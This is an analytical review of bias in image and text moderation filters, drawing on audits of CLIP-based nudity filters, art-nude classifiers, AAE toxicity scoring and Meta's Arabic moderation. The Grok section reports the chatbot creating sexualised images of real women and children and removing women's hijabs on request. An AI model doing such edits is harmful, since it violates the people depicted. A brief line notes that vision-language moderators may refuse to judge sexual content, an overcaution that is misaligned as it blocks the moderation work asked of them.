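| Age 30–64, web pictures | 0.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Age 65 and over, web pictures | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |

The CLIP classifier flagged women in the web pictures about 28 times as often as men. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for the camera. It flagged few men, and many of them had features that people associate with women.

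The web pictures may exaggerate the gap between women and men. Leu and colleagues note that Google collected them under looser rules, so more of them may be borderline. If the women in them wear swimwear or underwear more often than the men do, part of the gap comes from clothing, and the researchers did not compare men and women in similar clothes. The everyday photographs are better evidence, and CLIP-classifier still flagged women in them six times as often as men.

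The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The rates for women and men account for only about 795 of the 834 web pictures that CLIP-classifier flagged. Even if the remaining 39 all showed men, the rate for men would be just 1.2 per cent.

CLIP-distance flagged men and women equally often in the everyday photographs, although it uses the same type of CLIP encoder as CLIP-classifier. This suggests that most of CLIP-classifier's gap comes from the small network on top of the encoder and the pictures used to train that network. CLIP's embeddings must contain information about a person's sex for the small network to use, but a filter built on CLIP doesn't have to use it.

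All three filters flagged people with lighter skin more often. Leu and colleagues advise caution because about eight times as many pictures showed lighter skin as darker skin. But CLIP-classifier's result on the web pictures is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It flagged about 20 of the 1,048 pictures of people with darker skin, and would have flagged 88 at the rate for lighter skin.

The two groups may differ in other ways, such as the share of women. For that to explain the whole gap, women would have to appear in about 43 per cent of the pictures with lighter skin and 7 per cent of those with darker skin. Such a large difference seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

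A low flag rate is not necessarily good for people with darker skin, because a filter that reacts less to darker skin may also miss more sexual pictures of them, including pictures shared without their consent.

By age, NSFW-CNN and CLIP-distance flagged children up to 14 most often, while CLIP-classifier flagged 15-to-29-year-olds most. NSFW-CNN flagged only eight pictures of children, too few to distinguish its rate for them from its rate for young adults. CLIP-distance flagged 68 of the 745 pictures of children, more than twice its rate for adults aged 30 to 64. These figures come from the paper's table, and the filters named in its discussion of age are different.

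Many of the flagged children were babies without clothes or in nappies, so exposed skin probably contributed to the errors. These errors could be serious on a service that also runs a detector for minors, because an image flagged by both would appear to be child sexual abuse material.

Leu and colleagues then made heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. For CLIP-classifier, the maps highlighted the face in almost every picture. In one example, the map centred on a woman's face even though the man next to her was wearing much less. NSFW-CNN often reacted to hands and to people eating. CLIP-distance reacted to women's faces less often, but it also flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, which presumably resemble some of the 17 concepts. These findings come from looking through examples, so they do not show how often each cue was responsible.

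The audit did not measure under-blocking because Leu and colleagues knew of no reliable collection of sexual pictures to test the filters on and had ethical concerns about downloading such material. NSFW-CNN made few mistakes on harmless pictures, but it may have achieved this by letting more pornography through.

The three filters are also old, and newer systems work differently. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to describe a picture and check the description against written rules. Bao and colleagues chose this design partly because standards for sexual content vary between regions, and they report that it was up to 54.3 per cent more accurate than earlier methods, including commercial ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a system still flags harmless pictures of women more often than those of men. They also found that a vision-language model may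 refuse to judge a sexual picture because of its own safety training, a problem the older filters do not have.

### Nudes in art

Riccio and colleagues did measure under-blocking, on three other filters. NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 are publicly available models, and OpenNSFW2 is based on Yahoo's model. The third, Private Detector, comes from the dating app Bumble. The researchers tested the filters on pornography from Reddit, nudes from the online art collection WikiArt, and 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had removed. They got the removed works from Don't Delete Art, a campaign against online censorship of artists.

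| Share of pictures flagged | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 artworks removed by platforms | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| 3,173 nudes from WikiArt | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| 3,043 pornographic pictures | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive towards nudity in general rather than better at recognising art. NudeNet flagged almost as few of the WikiArt nudes and missed only 4 per cent of the pornography.

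The researchers counted every flag on a work of art as an error. They acknowledge that the line between art and pornography is disputed and that some artists blur it on purpose. The 143 works are also unusually hard cases, since platforms had already removed all of them.

NudeNet flagged 8.3 per cent of the female nudes on WikiArt and 5.5 per cent of the male nudes. Private Detector flagged 7.7 per cent of the female nudes and 4.5 per cent of the male nudes, while OpenNSFW2 flagged both at nearly the same rate. These gaps are much smaller than CLIP-classifier's gap on web pictures. The comparison is rough because the filters differ, but a person's sex may matter less as a cue when everyone pictured is naked.

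All three filters flagged 11 of the 53 nudes by the Russian painter Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. Style may be the reason, since Serebriakova painted fairly realistic bodies and Modigliani simplified and stretched them.

Riccio and colleagues trained the three filters further on WikiArt nudes and pornography to teach them the difference. All three then correctly classified more than 95 per cent of new pictures from those two collections, but they passed only about 60 per cent of the removed artworks. Private Detector's pass rate on these artworks fell from 78.5 to 57.9 per cent.

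This looks like shortcut learning. Two thirds of the removed works are photographs or photorealistic drawings, while WikiArt is mostly paintings. The filters may therefore have learned to tell paintings from photographs, which does not help them recognize artistic nude photographs. Riccio and colleagues conclude more broadly that the picture alone may not contain enough information to separate art from pornography.

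They had more success with CLIP and ten written phrases, five for art, such as "Nude Portraiture", and five for pornography. Their program labelled each picture as art or pornography according to which set of phrases matched it more closely. It passed 84.7 per cent of the removed artworks and 97.9 per cent of the WikiArt nudes, but caught only 82.8 per cent of the pornography. The pornographic pictures it missed mostly showed women in refined poses and lighting, and none showed intercourse. A service using it instead of NudeNet would spare many artists but let through about four times as much pornography.

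### What a filter removes from training data

When a developer uses a filter to clean training data, the filter's errors affect what the next model learns. The web pictures in Leu and colleagues' audit showed 1.75 times as many men as women. Filtering them with CLIP-classifier would have raised the ratio to 2.1.

OpenAI noticed this effect in its own work in 2022. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed sexual and violent pictures from the image generator's training data. OpenAI set the threshold for removal low because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the data, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

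OpenAI then compared two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one trained on all the pictures and one on the filtered set. Both produced more men than women when asked for "a ceo", but the version trained on the filtered set produced almost only men. OpenAI found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent.

Those two figures alone would not explain such a strong effect, since they imply that an equal mix of women and men would become 48% women and 52% men. The filters may have removed more of the women in some contexts than in others, or the generator may have exaggerated a small imbalance. Caption words are also only a rough measure of who is in the pictures.

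OpenAI gives two possible reasons why its filter removed images of women more often. The original data may show women in sexualised settings more often, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more of them. The filter itself may also be biased. OpenAI's figures do not separate the two effects, but Leu and colleagues' results on everyday photographs suggest that filter bias is a realistic explanation.

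To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave more weight to the kinds of pictures that the filters had thinned out. It trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability P that a picture came from the unfiltered data instead of the filtered data, and multiplied the picture's influence in training by

weight = P / (1 − P).

A picture with a P of 0.8 therefore counted four times. With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1 per cent. The method cannot bring back a kind of picture that the filters removed entirely, because no pictures of that kind are left to weight.

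The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that OpenAI also loosened its filters for that version, which enlarged the training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

### Traditional dress and the wording of the rule

Platforms sometimes remove harmless pictures that were classified correctly. Between 2015 and 2017, they restricted images of several traditions in which women do not cover their breasts.

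In April 2015, Brazil's culture ministry posted a 1909 photograph of an Indigenous Botocudo couple on Facebook to promote an online archive. The woman's breasts were bare. Facebook removed the picture, then restored it after the culture minister, Juca Ferreira, announced that Brazil would sue.

In March 2016, the Arrernte writer Celeste Liddle shared a speech she had given for International Women's Day. The Australian magazine that published it had illustrated it with a photograph of two bare-breasted Aboriginal women painted for a ceremony. Facebook removed the post and temporarily suspended her account. In its published rules, the company said it restricted nudity because some users' culture or age might make them sensitive to it. By that reasoning, Facebook can stop people from showing their own ceremonies because people from another culture might be sensitive to the nudity in them.

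In 2017, YouTube restricted videos of Swazi and Zulu dances. Lazi Dlamini, whose company TV Yabantu published such videos, protested with more than 200 cultural groups. YouTube lifted the restrictions and said its rules allowed nudity in traditional settings.

It is unclear whether software or a person made the first decision in these disputes, but YouTube and Facebook were at fault in different ways. YouTube's restrictions broke its own rules, as the company described them, so a more accurate classifier or a better-informed moderator could have prevented them. Facebook's rules at the time banned most pictures of female nipples, with exceptions for breastfeeding, mastectomy scars and works of art. Even a perfect classifier would have removed Liddle's photograph, because the rules made no exception for ceremonial dress.

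Many current rules draw a similar line. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, a guide to its commercial classifiers, defines visible female nipples as "NSFW" but shirtless men as merely "suggestive". Customers decide which classes to block. The table uses Hive's definitions to sort some of the cases above by who is responsible if a service blocks the picture.

| Picture | Class under Hive's definitions | Reason for a block |
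|---|---|---|
| A clothed woman eating lunch | clean | classifier error |
| An unclothed baby | clean | classifier error |
| A bare-breasted woman at a traditional dance | NSFW | the rule as written |
| A bare-chested man at the same dance | suggestive | the customer's choice to block "suggestive" pictures |
| A classical painting of a nude | NSFW, but not "realistic NSFW" | the customer's choice of class |

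When a policy treats female and male nipples differently, inferring sex is also part of the classifier's intended task, because it has to classify a bare chest as a woman's or a man's. That doesn't justify flagging a clothed woman because of her face.

In January 2021, the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled on an Instagram post from Brazil that showed symptoms of breast cancer, with female nipples visible in five of the eight photographs. Meta's rules allowed such pictures for health education, but an automated classifier had wrongly removed the post. The Board called for better detection of text in pictures, since the Portuguese heading made the post's purpose clear.

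The second ruling, in January 2023, went further and criticised the rule. An American couple who identified as transgender and non-binary had posted photographs of themselves bare-chested with their nipples covered, and Meta had removed the photographs as sexual solicitation. The Board overturned the removals. It also objected that Meta's nudity policy assumes everybody is either male or female, so moderators have to guess the sex of people in pictures. It asked for criteria that do not discriminate by sex or gender.

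Neither ruling concerned traditional dress. A platform could permit the dancers' pictures by dropping the distinction between men and women and allowing bare chests for everyone. It could also keep the distinction and add an exception for ceremonies. The classifier would then have to recognise a reed dance and distinguish the dancers' dress from a costume in a pornographic film, which would require examples of both.

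### Pictures that violate someone without nudity

For a woman who always covers her hair in public, a photograph of her without a headscarf can be as intimate as a nude. If someone shares it against her will, a filter for sexual content will probably pass it, because it may show only her face and hair.

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 defines intimate images to include material that shows nudity, sexual acts or use of the toilet, and material that shows a person without attire of religious or cultural significance. The attire category applies only if the person consistently wears the attire in public because of their religious or cultural background, and the picture shows them in circumstances in which an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy. A victim can complain to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, who can order a service to remove the picture.

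England and Wales decided against such a provision. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) acknowledges evidence that these pictures can cause serious harm, but recommends limiting the definition to images that are sexual, nude, partially nude or of toileting. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, argued that including religious dress would make the offence depend on each person's idea of what is intimate and leave its limits unclear. It added that people may have non-religious reasons for regarding a picture as intimate, so a religious exception would treat similar victims differently. It also expected prosecutors to find it hard to show that the person who shared the picture knew what it meant to the victim.

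The last argument is the strongest when applied to a criminal offence, because a person who did not know may not deserve punishment. It carries less weight when applied to removing a picture, which punishes nobody. The objection about subjectivity also applies to the Law Commission's own definition, which excludes whatever is "ordinarily seen on a public street", such as a man's bare chest. What people ordinarily see varies with local custom.

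In its *Intimate Image Abuse Consultation Response (Law Commission)* (2021), Muslim Women's Network UK had asked for a definition broad enough to allow for such differences, citing the risk of forced marriage and honour-based abuse. The Law Commission shared the concern about honour-based abuse but pointed out that people can also endanger someone by sharing a dating profile, a picture of them drinking alcohol or their whereabouts. It asked the government to consider whether that conduct needed a separate response.

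Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, sharing a picture without consent is an offence in England and Wales if it shows the person "in an intimate state", which is close to the Law Commission's definition. Campaigners kept pressing for a wider definition. Changing Lives' *Tackling intimate image abuse through policy and practice* describes an amendment naming the hijab and the niqab, which the charity worked on with the MP Jess Phillips in early 2024. SCL's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025) reports that the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee recommended in March 2025 that the definition include "culturally intimate" images.

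The committee's wording resembles the Australian law but covers people who "commonly" wear the attire. A woman who covers her hair on most days, but not on holiday abroad, might qualify under the British proposal but fail the Australian test. *UK Government Rejects Recommendations to Tackle NCII Abuse*, by the British online safety charity SWGfL, reports that the government rejected 14 of the committee's 19 recommendations in whole or in part. SWGfL mainly criticises the refusals to create a civil route for removing pictures, extend the time limit for prosecution and ban possession.

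### Grok and the removed headscarves

In late December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok created and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to estimates in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Some users asked Grok to add or remove religious or cultural dress, such as a hijab, a sari or a nun's habit. For WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* (2026), Tenbarge reviewed 500 Grok images from 6 to 9 January and found such changes in about 5 per cent of them. In one case, an account with more than 180,000 followers replied to a picture of three women in hijabs and abayas (long, loose robes) by telling Grok to remove the hijabs and dress the women for a New Year's party. Grok returned a picture of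 them with loose hair and partly see-through dresses, which received more than 700,000 views.

X suspended some accounts that shared sexualised images, but many posts about religious clothing were still online several days later. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X announced restrictions on 14 January to stop Grok from undressing real people. Such restrictions would protect a woman whose headscarf Grok replaces with hair only if the company counts removing a headscarf as undressing.

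The law has a similar gap. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove sexual images within two days of a victim's request, but WIRED notes that pictures with a hijab removed or added are not always sexually explicit. Australia's law covers altered pictures as well as real ones, but only in circumstances where people expect privacy. An edited picture that seems to show a woman at a party or in the street may not meet that condition.

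A filter that relies on bare skin would catch some of these edits, such as a sari turned into a bikini, but it would miss a headscarf turned into long hair. It could even rate an edited picture as safer than the original, for example when a shirt and trousers replace a sari, which often leaves the waist and arms bare. In 2024, the X account DignifAI gained more than 50,000 followers by using AI to add clothes to pictures of women and remove their tattoos. A skin filter would have been even less likely to flag these edited pictures than the originals.

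### The same picture of another person

Better training could teach a classifier to recognise a missing headscarf only if the picture indicated that one was missing. One twin sister might always cover her hair in public while the other never does. A portrait with uncovered hair may violate the first sister but be an ordinary profile picture for the second. A classifier that receives only the picture has to give both portraits the same score.

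An image filter can at best estimate how often pictures of women with uncovered hair are harmful. Suppose a service receives a million such pictures, and 100 of them show women who always cover their hair in public and did not agree to the upload. A filter that blocked all million pictures would be right once in 10,000 cases.

The filter could improve its precision by using ethnicity as a proxy for religion, and religion as a proxy for whether a woman chooses to wear a headscarf. If it blocked pictures of only the 100,000 women it classified as coming from Muslim families, and these included 90 of the 100 victims, it would be right for nine women in every 10,000. The other 99,910 would lose their pictures because of how they look, and many of them would have chosen not to wear a headscarf.

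Ordinary nude pictures don't show whether the person in them consented, either. In the Women and Equalities Committee's *Government’s response to WEC’s NCII report* (2025), a letter to the justice ministry, the committee's chair pointed out that nobody can identify non-consensual intimate image abuse from the image alone, because someone has to establish whether the person consented. A platform can avoid that question for nudity by banning it altogether, though this also blocks pictures that people share willingly. A platform cannot reasonably do the same for pictures that show women's hair.

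The service that makes an edit has more evidence than a platform that later receives the finished picture, because only the service has the original photograph and the user's request. In the case of the three women in abayas, the user asked Grok to remove the hijabs. A rule against removing religious dress from pictures of real people could have stopped that edit without any guess about the women's faith. It would also stop a woman from making the same edit to her own photograph, unless the service could verify who she was.

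That leaves reports from victims, who know what they wear and what they agreed to. In March 2026, the British government proposed requiring platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report (Hanson, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). A report can supply facts that the picture lacks, but under a definition limited to nudity, sexual acts and toileting, a platform could receive a truthful report about a removed headscarf and have no duty to act on it.

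## Dialect, names and ways of speaking as cues in text moderation

Dialect, slang, religious phrases and the names people use for their own group can reveal who wrote a post. Many services run filters that score each message for toxicity, meaning how rude, hateful or abusive it is. If that score varies with the writer's ethnicity, religion or sexuality, the filter shows unintended dependence.

### The same meaning in two varieties of English

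African American English (AAE) is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, common among Black Americans but not limited to them. In AAE, "his ass" can mean "him". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested pairs of sentences on Perspective, a toxicity filter from Alphabet. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95 per cent, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless. The greeting "What's up, bro!" scored 7 per cent, while an AAE version with a reclaimed racial slur, which is friendly among many Black speakers, scored 90 per cent.

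The error works like the one with the school uniform. Suppose that 5 per cent of messages are abusive in both varieties of English, and that "ass" appears in 10 per cent of the abusive ones. In general American English it appears in only 0.5 per cent of harmless messages, so the chance that a message containing it is abusive is

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.005 × 0.95) = 51 per cent.

If 5 per cent of harmless messages in African American English (AAE) contain the word, an AAE message containing it has only a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. A filter trained mostly on general American English will apply the 51 per cent chance from that variety to everyone.

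In African American English, "his ass" can mean "him". A filter that doesn't recognize this construction has little to go on except "ass", a word that is often rude elsewhere. Poor language skill can therefore cause a filter to rely on a proxy cue, which makes the two problems hard to separate. However, a filter with poor language skill should also miss insults in the dialect, whereas one that merely associates the dialect with abuse should mostly err by scoring harmless messages too high.

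### How the association got into the filters

Sap and colleagues traced the problem to two collections of tweets widely used to train such filters. Paid online workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one collection as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. In both collections, tweets that looked more like AAE were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive".

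They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets from the same source. They also ran both classifiers on 56 million tweets sorted by estimated dialect and on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey.

| | Trained on 25,000 tweets ("offensive") | Trained on 100,000 tweets ("abusive") |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, AAE | 46.3% | 26.0% |
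| False positive rate, white-aligned English | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy, AAE | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy, white-aligned English | 87.5% | 82.7% |
| Average score, AAE tweets | 38.7% | 24.6% |
| Average score, white-aligned tweets | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| Average score, Black authors | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Average score, white authors | 13.5% | 7.4% |

The classifier trained on the smaller collection was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English, even though its false positive rate on AAE was five times as high. This happened because workers had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets in that collection as offensive. The classifier wrongly flagged 46.3 per cent of the other AAE tweets, but its total error on AAE was only 5.7 per cent, so those other tweets made up at most 12 per cent of the AAE sample. The collection's creators had searched Twitter for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database,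 so most of the AAE tweets they found contained such terms.

The false positive rates depend on the workers' labels being correct. If workers wrongly labelled a friendly AAE tweet as offensive and the classifier agreed, the tweet did not count as a false positive, so the real rate of over-blocking may have been higher. The average scores avoid this problem but rely on Sap and colleagues' stated assumption that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects.

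The gap between Black and white authors was smaller than the gap between dialects. One would expect this if the classifiers reacted to dialect, because many Black Americans write in African American English (AAE) only sometimes or never.

In another experiment, Sap and colleagues tested whether people label tweets differently when they know the dialect. They collected five new judgements of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, using a different group of workers for each. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect, and the researchers asked a third to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5 per cent of cases. This fell to 33.1 per cent among those who saw the dialect and 30.1 per cent among those asked to consider race.

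The experiment shows that the label depends partly on what the annotator knows about the speaker. The researchers had no independent record of which tweets were offensive, so they could not tell whether the lower figures were more accurate. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some annotators may have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced.

The finding also held beyond these two collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all of them predicted abuse more often in AAE, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Their paper, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), also cites evidence that common language-identification tools were more likely to misclassify AAE as non-English.

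### Names for groups and friendly insults

A filter can also learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. If most training comments that contain the word "queer" are attacks, the filter may give a high abuse score to someone who writes "I am a queer teacher". Dixon and colleagues described this problem in 2018 and proposed testing for it with artificial sentences. These sentences are simple enough for a filter to process in full, so a high score is good evidence that the filter is relying on the word rather than misreading the sentence.

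Blocklists make the same error because they remove any text that contains a listed word. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examines a blocklist of sexual terms that developers use to clean training data, and cites earlier work showing that such lists remove harmless writing by queer people and sex educators.

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) examines a case in which the words really are insults. LGBTQ people sometimes use "mock impoliteness", trading playful insults, which helps them cope with hostility from others. The researchers ran a widely used toxicity filter on tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States, and it rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

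The filter may have produced this result by reacting to words such as "gay", to reclaimed slurs and swearing, or to insults it could not recognise as jokes. Only the words for groups would clearly be a proxy for sexuality, while failing to recognise jokes would be a technical limitation. Comparing whole accounts cannot separate these causes. The white nationalists' scores also point to under-blocking, because people can express contempt for a group in polite language.

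### What current models do with dialect

Recent audits still find a dialect gap. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open toxicity model, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for AAE as for standard American English. Its score for "identity hate" (attacks on a group) was 8.8 times as high. These ratios do not measure how many harmless messages a service would block. If one message scores 1 per cent and another 8.8 per cent, a threshold of 50 per cent blocks neither. Ghimire built a tool with an adjustable threshold to show how this setting turns a gap in scores into unequal treatment.

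Services increasingly use general-purpose language models as moderators, and these models have a similar problem. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a 2026 audit in which several models rated sentences as more toxic and less professional in African American English than in standard English. Such audits depend on good translations, because a translator who adds slang or a swear word changes more than the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) addresses this by keeping only sentence pairs that annotators judged natural and on which the model's predictions were stable.

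That study measured how models continue a text, not how they moderate it. Six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters tended to prefer a continuation in standard English even when the preceding text was in AAE. Grammar had the strongest effect, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". A model can therefore react to AAE even when it contains no rude words, though the preference may just reflect how little AAE was in the training data.

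The training process may add to the gap. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are expected to prefer them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models were on average 4 per cent less accurate at matching human preferences on AAE texts, and often gave those texts lower scores. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that filters also remove a disproportionate amount of AAE from the text language models first train on.

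Models seem to have improved when a group is named openly. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes work by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text mentioned race, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some newer models show the opposite of the biases found in earlier research. A test that only swaps the names of groups could therefore miss the remaining problem with dialect. None of these audits repeats the 2019 tests on the same tweets, so we can't tell how much the dialect gap has changed.

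Some services use guard models, which are language models trained to check messages against a list of safety rules. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* compares three of them. Meta's Llama Guard agreed only weakly with the other two (Cohen's kappa was 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard). Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in their rules. In material that ordinary training-data filters had passed, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy. Disagreement between guard models is therefore poor evidence of bias against any group.

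Guard models also have trouble with politely worded prejudice. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that they detected open hate well but often missed stereotypes about groups. Llama Guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0 to 90 out of 100 depending on the test set. Hartmann and colleagues (2025), cited in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), report that commercial moderation services both over- and under-moderate hate speech aimed at groups.

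### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a wider conflict, in which Hamas fired rockets at Israel and Israel launched airstrikes on Gaza. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta then commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation. BSR examined internal data and individual cases, and published its findings in September 2022.

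BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also flagged potentially forbidden Arabic posts before users reported them, at a much higher rate than Hebrew posts. BSR found no intentional bias but found unintentional bias, meaning that neutral-looking rules and processes affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

Several causes contributed, and most were not learned proxy cues:

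- Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Even a very good Arabic classifier makes some mistakes, whereas a classifier that doesn't exist cannot wrongly flag anything. Its absence also left more forbidden Hebrew posts online.
- Meta may have sent Arabic posts to moderators who did not know the dialect. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were also likely to be less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because they learned from such moderators' decisions. This is a lack of language skill.
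- Meta's rules banned praise of organisations on a list based partly on US terrorism designations, which focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas governed Gaza, and the rules had no exception for praising its work as a government. A perfect classifier would have enforced the same rule.

In the clearest misuse of a name, a worker at one of Meta's contractors copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to the list of blocked hashtags. Instagram users also used that hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. A person, rather than a model, chose the name as a proxy for support of the armed group.

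BSR could not determine how much each cause contributed. Meta had no data on how many posts broke the rules in each country, so BSR had no correct removal rate to compare against. BSR also found that cases rose to as much as ten times the usual level on peak days, which left too few moderators in both languages.

Meta (2025) reports that since November 2024 a system has detected the dialect of Arabic posts and sent them to the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors but published no measurements. It also decided not to track how common hateful posts are for each protected characteristic, citing limited resources, so outsiders still lack figures that could show whether moderation misses more hateful posts about some groups than others.

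### One word with many meanings

The Arabic word "shaheed" often translates as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of accidents, wars and terrorist attacks. It is also a first name and, in some regions, a surname. Until 2024, Meta removed any post that applied the word to someone on its list of dangerous people, even in a news report. Meta said the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

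According to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, this rule meant that Meta would remove a neighbour's complaint about the state of a road if the road was named after a listed person and its name included "shaheed". The rule permitted posts in which a family called a relative killed by terrorists "shaheed" and named the attackers, but it made mistakes on such posts more likely.

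This was mainly a problem with the rule. Meta knew the word had several meanings but told moderators to treat it as praise, because judging context across so many posts is difficult. Even a filter that processed Arabic very accurately would have removed the complaint about the road. The family post broke no rule, so its removal was a different kind of error. Poor language skill, a learned association between the word and terrorism, or a hurried moderator could have caused it, and the Board's evidence does not show which.

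The Board commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts to see how people used the word after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a listed person or group. The review shows how common the harmless uses are, but it can't be used to estimate how often the ban was wrong, because the researchers could see only posts that Meta had left online and the ban covered only posts about listed people.

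The Board recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signs of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that is on Meta's list. Even then, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation should remain. A minority of the Board disagreed. Some argued that terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers, which can help them recruit. Others wanted more caution because nobody had good data on either the harm or the wrongful removals. CyberWell's *Shaheed* makes a similar objection, warning that the looser approach would leave harmful posts online.

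Meta accepted the change in full in July 2024, according to its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that the Board's data team later found a 19.5 per cent increase in daily posts that contained “shaheed” and had over 50,000 views. News events could explain some of that increase, and the figure does not distinguish mourning from praise of terrorists.

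The Board also asked Meta to publish the precision and recall of its classifiers by language. Meta declined, citing "a number of limitations". With those figures, outsiders could see whether the classifiers make more errors on Arabic posts, though they would need tests on specific words and dialects to find out why.

### Four languages with little training data

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) examines moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation. All four languages have millions of speakers but little of the labelled text needed to train good classifiers. The researchers interviewed users, moderators and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

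| Language | Users reporting a removal or restriction | A problem that interviewees described | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 57.8% | caste-based harassment stays online | rules that do not mention caste |
| Quechua | 42.2% | harmful terms with no Spanish equivalent stay online | rules translated from English into Spanish and then Quechua |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41.4% | Tunisian moderators review posts from the Gulf | lack of dialect skill |
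| Kiswahili | 22.4% | mostly Kenyan moderators review Tanzanian posts | lack of local knowledge |

The percentages come from users' reports of their own experiences and are not error rates. Some of the removed posts probably broke the rules, and the survey had no comparison group of English speakers. About two thirds of the Tamil users whose posts were restricted thought the platform wanted to silence their opinions, but users cannot see whether a classifier, a moderator or a government request was responsible.

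Most of the documented problems point to a poor understanding of the dialects or unsuitable rules. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) explains that some words change meaning between Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. Thakur, in *New CDT research report*, attributes inaccurate automated moderation of these dialects to poor training data and a lack of diversity in the teams building the tools. Neither finding shows that a classifier treats a dialect as a sign of abuse. Testing that would require pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two dialects, as in the American studies.

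Moderators' working conditions are another possible cause. The moderators Elswah and colleagues interviewed had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which would leave about 30 to 40 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. At that speed, a moderator may react to a familiar word even when the post is in their own dialect.

Local rules can account for different meanings, but moderators can mix them up. TikTok allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a stimulant plant that people chew, but banned the same posts from Tanzania, and moderators told the researchers that they often forgot which rule applied where. Rules that follow local norms can also silence people who challenge those norms, for instance on women's or LGBTQ rights.

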